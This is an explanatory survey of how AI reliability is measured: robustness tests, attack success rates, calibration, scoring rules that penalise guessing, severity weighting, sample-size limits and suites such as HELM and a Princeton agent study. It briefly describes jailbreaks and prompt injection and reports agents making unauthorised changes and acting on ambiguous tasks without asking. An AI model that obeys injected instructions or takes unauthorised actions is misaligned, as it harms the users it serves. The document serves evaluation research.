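- GPT-4o wrote five new versions of each instruction in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments.
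- The tools returned the same information in another format, so that a departure time of "14:00:00" might become "2:00 PM" under a renamed field.
- Tool calls ran into simulated faults, such as time-outs and server errors, 20% of the time.

Most models scored close to the maximum when formats changed or tools failed, but results with reworded instructions varied widely. Rewording reduced most leading models' accuracy only a little on τ-bench, but caused marked drops for several models on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's airline tools limit the damage because they allow only a few valid actions. On the open web, an agent that slightly misreads a question can start with the wrong search and build every later step on it. The newest models generally handled rewording a little better than older ones.

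Rabanser and colleagues call it counterintuitive that agents handle technical failures well but struggle with changes in wording. The design of the fault test offers a simpler explanation. In their pseudocode, 20% of tool calls develop a fault, and the software around each tool retries a faulty call up to three times, with success chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. An error therefore reaches the agent in only about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), and an agent that makes ten calls has about an 81% chance of never seeing one. A near-perfect score on this test is therefore weak evidence of how an agent would cope with a tool that stays broken. The format test was also fairly mild, and Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that it left out database migrations and new versions of a tool's interface.

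The rewording results have two weaknesses. First, the procedure as described removes very short rewrites but doesn't check that the others keep their meaning. One published example, from a more aggressive setting than the main results used, turns "3 checked bags" into three bags that the traveller has "with me". An agent could reasonably take that to mean hand luggage, and the scorer would count the faulty rewrite as a robustness failure. Second, the airline test is small. Each task accounts for almost four percentage points of accuracy, so small differences between models may be due to chance.

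### Why an attack test gives only an upper bound

Average performance is a suitable measure for accidental changes, such as customers' typos, because nobody chooses which inputs they affect. An attacker looks for inputs that make the system fail, so the evaluator needs to know how it performs in the worst case.

RobustBench, a leaderboard for image classifiers, turns this into a number. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, define robust accuracy as the share of pictures that a model classifies correctly under every allowed change:

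robust accuracy = share of pictures x for which the model's label for x + δ is correct for all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

Here δ is the change to the picture, ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single colour value, and ε is the limit on that largest change. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, the main leaderboard uses ε = 8/255. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so no value may change by more than 8. Researchers chose this limit so that the correct label should stay the same.

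A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, and nobody can try every combination of changes. RobustBench instead runs AutoAttack, a sequence of four automated attacks, each applied to the pictures that the earlier ones failed to break. When an attack succeeds, it proves that the model is vulnerable on that picture. When all four fail, a better attack might still succeed. The measured score can therefore be too high but not too low:

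certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under the attacks tried.

Certified accuracy, the lower bound, counts only pictures for which a mathematical proof shows that no allowed attack can succeed. These proofs often badly underestimate robustness, so RobustBench reports only the upper bound.

The top CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench in 2021 classified 92.23% of unaltered pictures correctly and 66.58% under AutoAttack. Adding one more attack lowered the second figure only to 66.56%, partly because RobustBench excludes several types of defence that obstruct standard attacks without making a model much more robust. Elsewhere, researchers have designed attacks for specific defences and broken many that had seemed strong.

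By early 2025, the best models had passed 70% under the same limit, still far below their accuracy on unaltered pictures. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a paper on attacks and defences in machine learning, describes even this simplified problem as largely unsolved. The limit is also open to dispute. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) found that AutoAttack at 8/255 alters pictures so much that simple detectors catch nearly all the attacks. A system with such a detector might be safer in practice than its classifier's score suggests, at least until attackers learn to evade the detector.

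### Why prompts have no agreed perturbation size

Pixel values are numbers, so an evaluator can measure how much each one has changed. If all the changes are small, the picture usually still shows the same thing. Text has no equally convenient measure. Counting changed words would treat "Do not refund this order" as closer to "Refund this order" than "Please send the customer's money back" is, even though the first reverses the meaning and the second almost preserves it.

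Researchers can still define robustness for prompts in the same form as for images. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, uses a perturbation neighbourhood B_ε(x), the set of altered prompts within a limit ε of the original prompt x. The hard decision is how to measure the distance between prompts. A limit on changed characters covers typos but excludes most paraphrases, while a limit on changes in meaning requires a person or another model to judge meaning.

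Rando and colleagues give a further reason, based on the attack's purpose. Making a classifier label a cat as a dog is only interesting if the picture still shows a cat, so the attacker has to stay close to the original. A limit on pixel changes roughly enforces this. A jailbreak is an input that gets past a language model's safeguards, for example to obtain instructions for building a weapon. The model should not give those instructions whatever the input, so a distance limit would exclude attacks that matter just as much as the ones it allowed. Harmless rewording is closer to the image case, because the new version must keep the question's meaning for the right answer to stay the same.

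Evaluators could set artificial limits for language too, such as allowing the attacker only a fixed number of extra words. Rando and colleagues favour narrow problems of this kind for scientific work because progress on them can be measured. They also present the opposing view, that researchers have moved on from toy problems to the attacks that real systems face. Both kinds of test are useful, because a model that fails under a narrow limit is certainly vulnerable, but passing is not evidence that it can withstand attackers who ignore the limit.

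### Attack success rates for language models

Without an agreed distance, most attack tests on language models report the attack success rate:

attack success rate = attacks that reach their goal / attacks attempted.

When an attacker gets several tries at each target, evaluators usually count the target as broken if any try succeeds, so the attack success rate depends on the number of tries. If each try has an independent 5% chance of success, the rate is 5% with one try per target, about 40% with ten, and more than 99% with a hundred. This is the same measure as pass@k, with a successful attack counted as a pass. Real tries are not independent, and some targets may never break, but extra tries can never lower the rate.

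Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TRUSTVIS*, ran an automated attack of this kind against Llama 2 7B, a model from 2023. They kept modifying each attack until it succeeded or reached a maximum number of attempts. The attack succeeded on 350 prompts and failed on 170, a success rate of 67%. In the largest category of requests, on non-violent crimes, successful attacks took 19 attempts on average, but half took seven or fewer. Stopping after seven would have cut the success rate in that category from 66% to about 33%. Attack benchmarks can therefore report different success rates for the same model just because they allow different numbers of attempts.

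The upper bound is also looser for language models than for image classifiers. Automated attacks on images can follow the model's gradients, which show how to adjust each pixel to increase the error. Words can't be adjusted in tiny steps. Rando and colleagues report that human attackers still outperform automated methods at finding the worst inputs, so a model that passes an automated test may fail against a skilled person.

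Some tests report an attack success rate without using any attack technique. Paramkusham (2026), in *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, sent 200 harmful requests directly to three small models and counted every reply without a recognised refusal phrase as a success. This measures how often a model refuses an undisguised request, which is much easier than resisting a determined attacker.

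An attack test gives an upper bound on robustness only if its recorded successes are real. Paramkusham's work also shows how a scorer can record false successes. An earlier version of the scorer searched for refusal phrases without allowing for curly apostrophes, so it missed many refusals by Llama 3.2 1B and inflated that model's attack success rate several-fold. With the error fixed, further training on medical, legal or financial text raised the attack success rate of the safety-trained models by only 0.033 on average, although one model's rate rose by 0.103 after medical training.

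Model judges can also inflate the measured rate of harmful replies. Rando and colleagues note that many of them classify any reply other than a refusal as harmful, even if it contains nothing dangerous. A defence can score too well if it filters replies with a model similar to the judge, because the filter blocks the replies the judge would have flagged and both miss the same harmful ones.

Agents also face prompt injection, in which a web page, email or document contains an attacker's instructions and the agent carries them out as if they came from the user. Success can be easier to score than with jailbreaks, because a program can check whether the agent sent the forbidden email or made the payment. However, a realistic environment with working tools is expensive to build, so most tests rely on simulations. The evaluator also has to report how many ordinary tasks the agent still completes,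 because an agent could avoid every attack by email by refusing to open any, which would make it useless as an assistant.

The 2025 evidence on defences is discouraging. Rabanser and colleagues did not test attacks themselves, but they cite work by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues in which stronger attacks, adapted to the defences, got past protections against both jailbreaks and prompt injection. Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may be harder to attack on average, but argue that worst-case robustness has barely improved. Progress is also hard to track because companies update their models and filters without announcing it. When a published attack stops working, outsiders often cannot tell whether the company has fixed the underlying weakness or only blocked that attack.

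## Confidence and severity: whether failures are foreseeable and how much they cost

Even a consistent and robust system makes mistakes. They do less damage if they are easy to correct, or if the system marks its doubtful answers so that a person can check those and accept the rest. Evaluators therefore compare a system's confidence with its results and weight its failures by severity.

### Getting a confidence figure from a model

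The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask for it. Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent after it finished a task. They gave it the full record of its run and a list of things to consider, such as whether it had met errors, and it had to reply with a number from 0 to 100. If the software could not find a number in the reply, it estimated one from the errors in the run. In Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a leaderboard based on 2,500 expert-written questions, models are asked for their answer and confidence together.

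Developers with access to a model's internals can instead read the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The model's probabilities closely matched the share of correct answers after its initial training on text, but matched it less closely after reinforcement learning.

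Rabanser and colleagues chose self-assessment because companies that sell access to leading models usually hide these probabilities. Ordinary users can also ask a question several times and count how often the answers agree, although Rabanser and colleagues call self-assessment the only method open to them. Asking repeatedly costs more, and it gives high confidence to a mistake that the system makes every time.

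### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

Kalai and colleagues explain calibration with weather forecasts. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain, and likewise for every other percentage. To test a model, evaluators group its N answers by confidence and compute

calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy in group b − average confidence in group b|,

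where n_b is the number of answers in group b. A score of 0 is perfect.

Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success carries higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure:

discrimination = (pairs where the success has higher confidence + ½ × tied pairs) / all success–failure pairs.

A score of 1 means that every success ranks above every failure, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

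The Brier score is the average squared distance between confidence and result:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²,

where cᵢ is the confidence in answer i, and yᵢ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better.

Suppose three systems each answer ten questions and get seven right.

| | System X | System Y | System Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the seven right answers | 70% each | 95% each | 100% for five, 40% for two |
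| Confidence in the three wrong answers | 70% each | 85% each | 40% each |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0.29 | 0 |
| Discrimination | 0.5 | 1 | 0.86 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.12 |

System X gives 70% confidence to each of its ten answers and gets seven right, so it is perfectly calibrated. But its confidence does not distinguish its successes from its failures, because all 21 success–failure pairs are ties. Its Brier score is (7 × 0.3² + 3 × 0.7²) / 10, or 0.21.

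System Y assigns higher confidence to every success than to any failure, but its confidence in the failures is far too high. Its calibration error is 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.85 = 0.29, and its Brier score is (7 × 0.05² + 3 × 0.85²) / 10 ≈ 0.22.

System Z is right on all five answers it gives with 100% confidence and on two of the five it gives with 40%, so it is also perfectly calibrated. Its confidence is higher for the correct answer than for the wrong one in 15 of the 21 pairs and tied in the other six. Counting each tie as half, its discrimination is 18/21. Its Brier score is (2 × 0.6² + 3 × 0.4²) / 10, or 0.12.

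X doesn't help a company that wants a person to check only doubtful answers. With Z, checking the five answers at 40% catches all three errors. With Y, checking the three answers at 85% is enough, but the company needs past results to learn that 85% from Y is a warning sign. X and Y have nearly the same Brier score despite their opposite faults, so the Brier score cannot replace the other two indicators. Calibration and discrimination can also change separately over time. Rabanser and colleagues found that newer models improved more clearly in calibration than in discrimination.

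The score also depends on how ties are treated. The formula that Rabanser and colleagues print gives no credit for ties, so X would score 0, the same score it would get if it always ranked its failures above its successes.

The Brier score has the advantage that a system cannot improve it by misreporting its confidence. If an answer has a chance p of being right and the system reports c, the expected penalty is

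p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p).

The first term on the right is zero only when c = p, so a system scores best by reporting its actual chance of being right. The second term shrinks as p approaches 1. A system that is right 95% of the time and reports 95% confidence in every answer therefore scores 0.0475, far better than Z, although its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. This indicator thus depends on raw accuracy, even though Rabanser and colleagues describe their indicators as independent of it.

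Calibration error is unreliable on small samples. A perfectly calibrated system that gives 70% confidence to each of ten answers will show a calibration error of about 0.11 on average, because it will often get six or eight right instead of seven.

On very hard questions, calibration error mostly reflects the model's confidence. When Scale AI launched its leaderboard in early 2025, the models tested had accuracy below 10% and calibration error above 80%. Scale AI squares the gaps before averaging them, which gives large gaps more weight, so its figures are not directly comparable with those from the formula above.

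### Why counting only right answers rewards guessing

A system can decline to answer when its confidence is low, but most benchmarks give it no credit for doing so. If a model doesn't know someone's birthday, guessing "September 10" has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues prove that whenever a right answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, declining is never the best choice, however unsure the model is.

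OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the paper, gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last row below adds a scoring rule that gives half a point for declining to answer.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Declined | 52% | 1% |
| Score counting right answers only | 22 | 24 |
| Score with one point off per error | −4 | −51 |
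| Score with half a point for declining | 48 | 24.5 |

The older o4-mini scores two points higher on accuracy than gpt-5-thinking-mini but makes almost three times as many errors. Either change to the scoring reverses the order, and a much smaller change would be enough. A penalty of just over 0.04 points per error, or a credit of 0.04 points for declining, puts gpt-5-thinking-mini ahead. With a full point off per error, however, a system that declined every question would score 0 and rank above both.

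Kalai and colleagues use this incentive to explain why language models still hallucinate, or produce plausible falsehoods. They trace the first errors to pretraining, when a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Producing valid statements is harder than recognising them, and under the paper's assumptions the share of false output is at least roughly twice the error rate in recognising valid statements. Some facts, such as birthdays, also follow no pattern a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes.

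Later training could teach the model to answer "I don't know" in such cases. But developers tune models to score well on benchmarks, and nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for that answer. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit. A year later, *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) found that four dominant benchmarks still gave none. It also describes how the incentive to guess can enter training directly. When developers train a model on GSM8K's word problems and reward only the correct number, declining to answer earns the same as a wrong answer, while a guess might be correct.

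This explanation is based on incentives and does not establish how much of today's hallucination comes from benchmarks. OpenAI accepts that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. The scoring is still a problem, because a buyer who looked only at accuracy would choose o4-mini.

### Scoring rules that make declining worthwhile

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses k points and declining earns a points. A model with a chance p of being right should answer only if p − k(1 − p) is greater than a, which means

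p > (k + a) / (k + 1).

Evaluators can use this formula to set the level of caution they want. Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence target t and deducting t/(1 − t) points per error. A target of 50% gives a penalty of 1, and 90% gives a penalty of 9. (For 75% the paper prints a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.)

Several 2026 papers use scoring rules that penalize errors. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) makes both the reward and the penalty depend on the target. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tests products that look up documents before answering, and deducts four points per error. *I-CALM* (2026) combines a penalty with credit for declining. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark of factual knowledge, deducts as much for an error as it awards for a right answer.

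| Scoring rule | Right | Declined | Wrong | Answering pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Artificial Analysis | 1 | 0 | −1 | 50% |
| *I-CALM* | 1 | 0.4 | −1 | 70% |
| Kalai and colleagues, 75% target | 1 | 0 | −3 | 75% |
| *Why RAGs Hallucinate* | 1 | 0 | −4 | 80% |
| *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, 85% target | 0.15 | 0 | −0.85 | 85% |

Evaluators disagree about whether to tell the model the scoring rule. Kalai and colleagues want it in the instructions for every question, because the best behaviour at any confidence target is then to answer when confidence exceeds the target and decline otherwise. If the rule is secret, a developer has to guess how cautious the evaluator wants the model to be. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* withholds its rule from the products to measure how cautious they are as sold. This is more useful to a buyer who will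 not write special instructions, while stating the rule tests whether a model can adapt its caution.

Adapting to a penalty requires a model to act on its own confidence. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) tests this by stating the penalty and asking the model for a confidence level and a decision. It then compares the points the model earned with those it would have earned by following its stated confidence. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) adds that a model may decline to answer because of a prompt's wording as well as its own uncertainty.

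Kalai and colleagues also want these rules in the main benchmarks, because a few separate hallucination tests will not outweigh hundreds that reward guessing. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) instead introduced its knowledge benchmark as a separate test. Its revised version appeared in October 2026, and Claude Fable 5.2 leads it with a net score of 67 out of 100 and an accuracy of 79%. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so the model got about 12% of the questions wrong and left about 9% unanswered or only partly answered.

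Artificial Analysis also reports a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. Claude Fable 5.2's rate is 12 out of 21, or more than half. Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest rate, at 4%. But a low rate does not require much knowledge: LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a rate of 8%, and a model that never answered would have a rate of 0%.

The best model therefore depends on how heavily errors are penalized. At a penalty of 9 points per error, Claude Fable 5.2's current answers would score 79 − 9 × 12, or −29, which is worse than declining every question. The model might decline more often if the instructions stated that penalty.

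### Weighting failures by severity

A fixed penalty treats all errors alike, and Kalai and colleagues consider it impractical to match the penalty to the real harm. The problem is greater for agents, which can do damage even when they complete the task.

*SABench*, the benchmark in *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), checks for such damage. It ran 11 models on 201 office-style tasks and recorded whether each run reached its goal and whether it made any change that the user had not authorised. Of the runs, 89.2% reached the goal, but 15.2% made an unauthorised change, and only 77.8% reached the goal without making one. About half of the unauthorised changes were visible to outsiders. On tasks with ambiguous instructions, the models acted without asking for clarification 38.8% of the time. These rates show how much a success score can leave out, but they are not estimates for ordinary office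 work, because the tasks include deliberate traps.

To take account of cost, Rabanser and colleagues, like Pan and colleagues, multiply the frequency of violations by their severity:

expected harm = probability of a violation × average severity of a violation.

Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o read the record of each run and rate the severity of each violation from 0 to 10. They converted these scores into weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 for low, medium and high severity, and counted only the worst violation in each task. An agent with low-severity violations in 4% of tasks therefore has the same expected harm, 0.01, as an agent with high-severity violations in 1% of tasks.

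The weights strongly affect the result. Here a destroyed database counts only four times as much as a minor slip, a ratio few companies would accept. The formula also gives scores of 6 to 8, which include exposed personal data, the medium weight of 0.5, although the instructions to the judge, GPT-4o, class those scores as high severity.

Even with better weights, a benchmark can miss rare disasters. Suppose one system causes a £10 loss in every tenth task, and another causes a £1 million loss once in a million tasks. Both cost £1 per task on average. In a test of 1,000 tasks, the first system will fail about 100 times, so the evaluator can estimate its cost well. The second has a 99.9% chance of not failing at all, in which case its measured cost is zero. Pan and colleagues expect that agents will commonly have mostly harmless failures and a few catastrophic ones.

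### How many failure-free trials a rare failure requires

A test without failures still sets a limit on how often a system can fail. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives

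p ≈ 3/n.

If a system has no failures in n independent trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. To show that a failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, an evaluator therefore needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. One failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n, so the evaluator would then need about 47,000 trials.

Common benchmarks are much smaller. With each task counted as one trial, the table shows the highest failure rate that would still be plausible after a perfect score. The first row is the corrected set of airline tasks that Rabanser and colleagues used, and the other sizes come from Artificial Analysis's list of evaluations.

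| Benchmark | Tasks | Highest plausible failure rate after no failures |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, corrected airline tasks | 26 | 10.9% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | 66 | 4.4% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 132 | 2.2% |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 1.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 0.12% |
| MMLU-Pro | 12,000 | 0.025% |

Even MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, could not rule out a failure rate of 1 in 5,000. The benchmarks closest to real work, in which agents use tools and change files, are among the smallest because their tasks are expensive to build and run.

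Rabanser and colleagues cite a far stricter target from aviation certification, less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing that aircraft meet it would require three billion hours without such a failure, which would take a thousand aircraft flying day and night more than 300 years. Aviation therefore also relies on other evidence, including analysis of possible failures and strict requirements for how flight software behaves. The limits of testing have long been known in statistics and software engineering. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) cites a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand on zero-failure bounds and a 1993 paper by Littlewood and Strigini on very small failure probabilities.

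Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same reasoning to safety tests that send harmful requests to a model. Kaur asks how far a clean result should shift belief between a given rate of harmful replies and half that rate. For 520 requests, the size of a benchmark called AdvBench, the answer depends heavily on the rate:

- If the choice is between 1% and 0.5%, a clean result multiplies the odds in favour of the lower rate by almost 14.
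- If the choice is between 0.1% and 0.05%, it multiplies them by only 1.3. A single harmful reply would shift them further in the opposite direction, by a factor of about 1.5.

Kaur concludes that safety benchmarks are informative about common harms, but audited eight test suites and found them several orders of magnitude too small for rare catastrophic ones. This position is better founded than dismissing clean results altogether, since 299 trials without a failure are enough to show a failure rate below 1%.

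Besides running more trials, evaluators can look for tests that separate safe systems from unsafe ones more sharply. In an example with invented rates, Kaur considers an attack campaign that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failed campaign is then as informative as about 4,400 clean replies in the comparison between failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05%. An attack that succeeds equally often against both kinds of model provides no evidence, however high its success rate. Pan and colleagues likewise recommend concentrating tests on conditions where failures are likely, such as corrupted memory or faulty tools. The resulting failure rate is not an estimate of the rate in ordinary use.

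The rule of three also depends on independent trials. Running each of Terminal-Bench's 66 tasks 100 times produces 6,600 runs, but they are little evidence of how a system would do on a 67th task. The scorer must detect failures too, and if it misses half of them, the limit doubles from 3/n to 6/n.

Above all, the trials must resemble real use, and evaluators can check this against operating records only after the system is in service. The system must also stay the same. Pan and colleagues argue that a change to the model, prompt or tools can invalidate earlier evidence, so the evaluator must repeat the affected tests. A company that updates its agent every month could need 30,000 new failure-free trials each month to keep claiming a failure rate below 1 in 10,000.

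## Test suites that measure many properties at once

Separate studies can measure a system's consistency, robustness, calibration and severity of failure. But if the studies use different systems and prompts, readers can't tell whether the most robust system is also the best calibrated. A holistic suite runs the same systems on the same tasks under the same settings. Each system's scores form a grid, with a row for each task and a column for each property. Readers can then compare systems on one property and see which properties each system is weak on.

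### HELM and its grid

HELM, a suite from Stanford University, is the best-known early example. Liang, Bommasani and colleagues built it because existing results were too patchy to compare models (*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, 2022). Before then, the average model had been tested on only 17.9% of HELM's core tasks, and some prominent models had no task in common. The team tested 30 models and raised the average to 96.0%.

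The grid combines 16 core tasks with seven properties: accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. Liang and colleagues measured 98 of the 112 combinations. They gave every model the same style of prompt with five worked examples, because changing the prompt could move a model's accuracy on the same task from 30% to 80%. The project took 17.4 million queries, $38,001 in fees for commercial models and about 19,500 hours of GPU time.

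The grid showed that accuracy, robustness and fairness usually rose together, partly because of how HELM defines them. Its robustness score is accuracy after changes such as typos, and its fairness score is accuracy after changes such as a switch of dialect, so a model that answers more questions correctly tends to do better on all three. There were still large exceptions, such as TNLG v2, a model from Microsoft and NVIDIA. Its accuracy on a test of questions about stories was the third best, at 72.6%, but fell to 38.9% when the inputs changed. Calibration had no consistent relationship with accuracy, since more accurate models had worse calibration on one multiple-choice test and better calibration on another.

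*HELM Arabic* (Mai, Taleb and Elhagry, 2025) added a leaderboard of seven Arabic-language benchmarks to HELM in December 2025. According to HELM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, the leaderboards have taken no new evaluations since 1 June 2026, so HELM no longer covers new models. Volunteers maintain the software, and some tests may stop working as companies withdraw models or change their services.

### What the main suites cover

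Later suites replaced some of the properties HELM measures with ones closer to trustworthiness. DecodingTrust (2023) examined OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in detail, while TrustLLM (2024) compared more models. COMPL-AI (2024) started from the EU AI Act and looked for benchmarks that could test its requirements. AILuminate, which the industry consortium MLCommons released in December 2024, measures only safety but covers many kinds of hazard. TrustMH-Bench (2026) is a suite for mental health.

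| Suite | Properties | Systems in the original study | Scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | Accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity, efficiency | 30 language models from 12 organisations | Mostly reference answers; a classifier for toxicity |
| DecodingTrust | Toxicity, stereotypes, privacy, machine ethics, fairness and three kinds of robustness | Mainly GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | Mostly reference answers and matching rules; a classifier for toxicity |
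| TrustLLM | Truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy, machine ethics | 16 language models | Answer keys, a trained classifier and model judges |
| COMPL-AI | Technical requirements under five of the EU expert group's seven headings | 12 language models | Mostly the rules of about 27 benchmarks |
| AILuminate | Safety, divided into 12 kinds of hazard | General-purpose chat systems | Several evaluator models together |
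| MultiTrust-X, from Zhang and colleagues | Truthfulness, robustness, safety, fairness, privacy | 30 models that handle text and images | A mix of objective and subjective measures |
| *TrustMH-Bench* | Reliability, crisis response, safety, fairness, privacy, robustness, resistance to flattery, ethics | General-purpose and specialised mental-health models | Varies between classification and free-text tasks |
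| Princeton study, from Rabanser and colleagues | Consistency, robustness, predictability, safety | Agents built on 15 models | Answer keys and database checks; the agent's own confidence; a model judge |

The original results of DecodingTrust, TrustLLM and COMPL-AI cover models from 2024 or earlier, so they don't show how today's systems perform. Their categories have lasted longer. *Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs* (2026), on small language models, describes TrustLLM's dimensions and reports scores for four of them. For Gemma-1.1-7B, one method of shrinking the model by removing some of its weights lowered the ethics score from 82.2% to 74.9% and the privacy score from 60.1% to 52.7%, but raised fairness from 44.7% to 54.5%. The average of the four scores fell by less than three points, so reporting only the average would have hidden most of the change.

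Recent suites often cover a single field or type of model, so their makers can choose properties that matter there. *TrustMH-Bench* has a separate category for whether a model recognises a suicidal user and directs that person to urgent help, which the makers of a general suite would have little reason to test. General-purpose models did well on many of its tasks but had weaknesses in ethics and in avoiding flattery, and their free-text answers were not robust. Specialised models conversed reasonably well but struggled with knowledge, risk and professional boundaries. No model excelled in every category. *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026), on interpreting leases, separates the correctness of an answer, the evidence for it and the decision to answer at all, because a model can get one of these wrong and the others right.

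Each property added to a suite also needs enough test items. *TrustLDM* (2026) covers safety, privacy and fairness in language diffusion models. One of its two safety sets has 50 harmful questions. A model that handled all 50 properly could still fail on up to about 6% of similar questions.

### The design of the Princeton study

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, from Princeton University, is the most detailed attempt to evaluate agents on a grid of properties. Rabanser and colleagues took the grid's four dimensions from aviation, nuclear power, car manufacturing and industrial process control, where engineers ask whether a system behaves the same way each time, copes with bad conditions, gives warning of its failures and limits their consequences. The study does not cover attacks or broader questions about an AI system's values.

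The 15 models come from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and range from Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) to Gemini 3.5 Flash (May 2026). Each agent went through the full set of tests on both GAIA and the audited τ-bench tasks: five runs per task, rewordings, format changes, tool faults, a confidence rating and a check by GPT-4o for violations.

The study calculates twelve metrics from these runs, all on a scale where 1 is best. Rabanser and colleagues chose the metrics before running the experiments, so they could not pick ones that suited their conclusion. The table gives the range and median across the 15 agents, calculated from Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which averages scores from the two benchmarks.

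| Dimension | Metric | What it compares | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Success or failure across runs | 0.55–0.87 | 0.70 |
| | Types of action | How often the agent takes each kind of action | 0.77–0.90 | 0.84 |
| | Order of actions | The sequence of steps | 0.58–0.78 | 0.71 |
| | Resources | Time, cost and number of calls | 0.68–0.81 | 0.74 |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy with and without tool failures | 0.81–1.00 | 1.00 |
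| | Formats | Accuracy before and after format changes | 0.82–1.00 | 0.96 |
| | Wording | Accuracy before and after rewording | 0.76–0.96 | 0.87 |
| Predictability | Calibration | Confidence and share of successes | 0.36–0.93 | 0.74 |
| | Discrimination | Confidence in successes and in failures | 0.54–0.75 | 0.65 |
| | Brier score, subtracted from 1 | Confidence and result, task by task | 0.43–0.84 | 0.74 |
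| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks without a violation | 0.67–0.99 | 0.94 |
| | Harm severity | Severity of the violations, subtracted from 1 | 0.39–0.88 | 0.47 |

### What the Princeton study found

Overall reliability, an average that leaves out safety, rose only slightly over 24 months of model releases, while accuracy climbed steadily. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues again point to τ-bench's limited set of actions as a possible reason.

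Part of the contrast between accuracy and reliability comes from the scale, because a weak agent starts with a high reliability score and has less room to improve. The agent ranked last for reliability has an accuracy of 16.7% and a reliability of 0.69, while the top agent has 74.6% and 0.87. The top agent is therefore 58 points higher in accuracy and 18 points higher in reliability. The difference between the two gains is much smaller when they are measured by how far the top agent reduces the shortfall from a perfect score, which is 70% for accuracy and 58% for reliability. The flat results on GAIA are stronger evidence that accuracy can rise without reliability.

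**Consistency** remained weak. The median outcome score was 0.70, which an agent would get if about one run in twelve on every task went against its usual result. The least accurate agent had the fifth-best outcome score, 0.80, because it failed so consistently. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task, so their runs differ more.

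They also report that agents choose similar types of action in each run but vary the order. Some of this difference is built into the metrics, because two runs with the same steps in the same order must contain the same types of action, but runs can also contain the same types of action in a different order. The finding still matters to anyone who audits an agent's work, since a changing order makes the work harder to check or undo.

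A correction made the consistency results less severe. The preprint's formula gave a task 0 whenever its five runs were not unanimous, so four successes out of five scored the same as three. Four readers independently reported the error, and the corrected formula gives 0.36 for four out of five. Before the correction, *New Paper*, a post on the preprint by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, reported outcome scores of 30% to 75%, but for a slightly different set of models.

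**Robustness** was high for format changes and faults, and lower for rewording. Automatic retries hid most of the faults from the agents. On GAIA, robustness had no clear relationship with question difficulty.

**Predictability** improved mainly through calibration. Older models often expressed high confidence on tasks they failed, while the confidence of newer models, especially Claude models, was closer to their actual success rate. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but stagnated or fell on GAIA. Even on τ-bench, most models' confidence was no better than chance at distinguishing successful runs from failed ones. However, an agent that solves 80% of 26 tasks fails only about five, so these results depend on very few failures.

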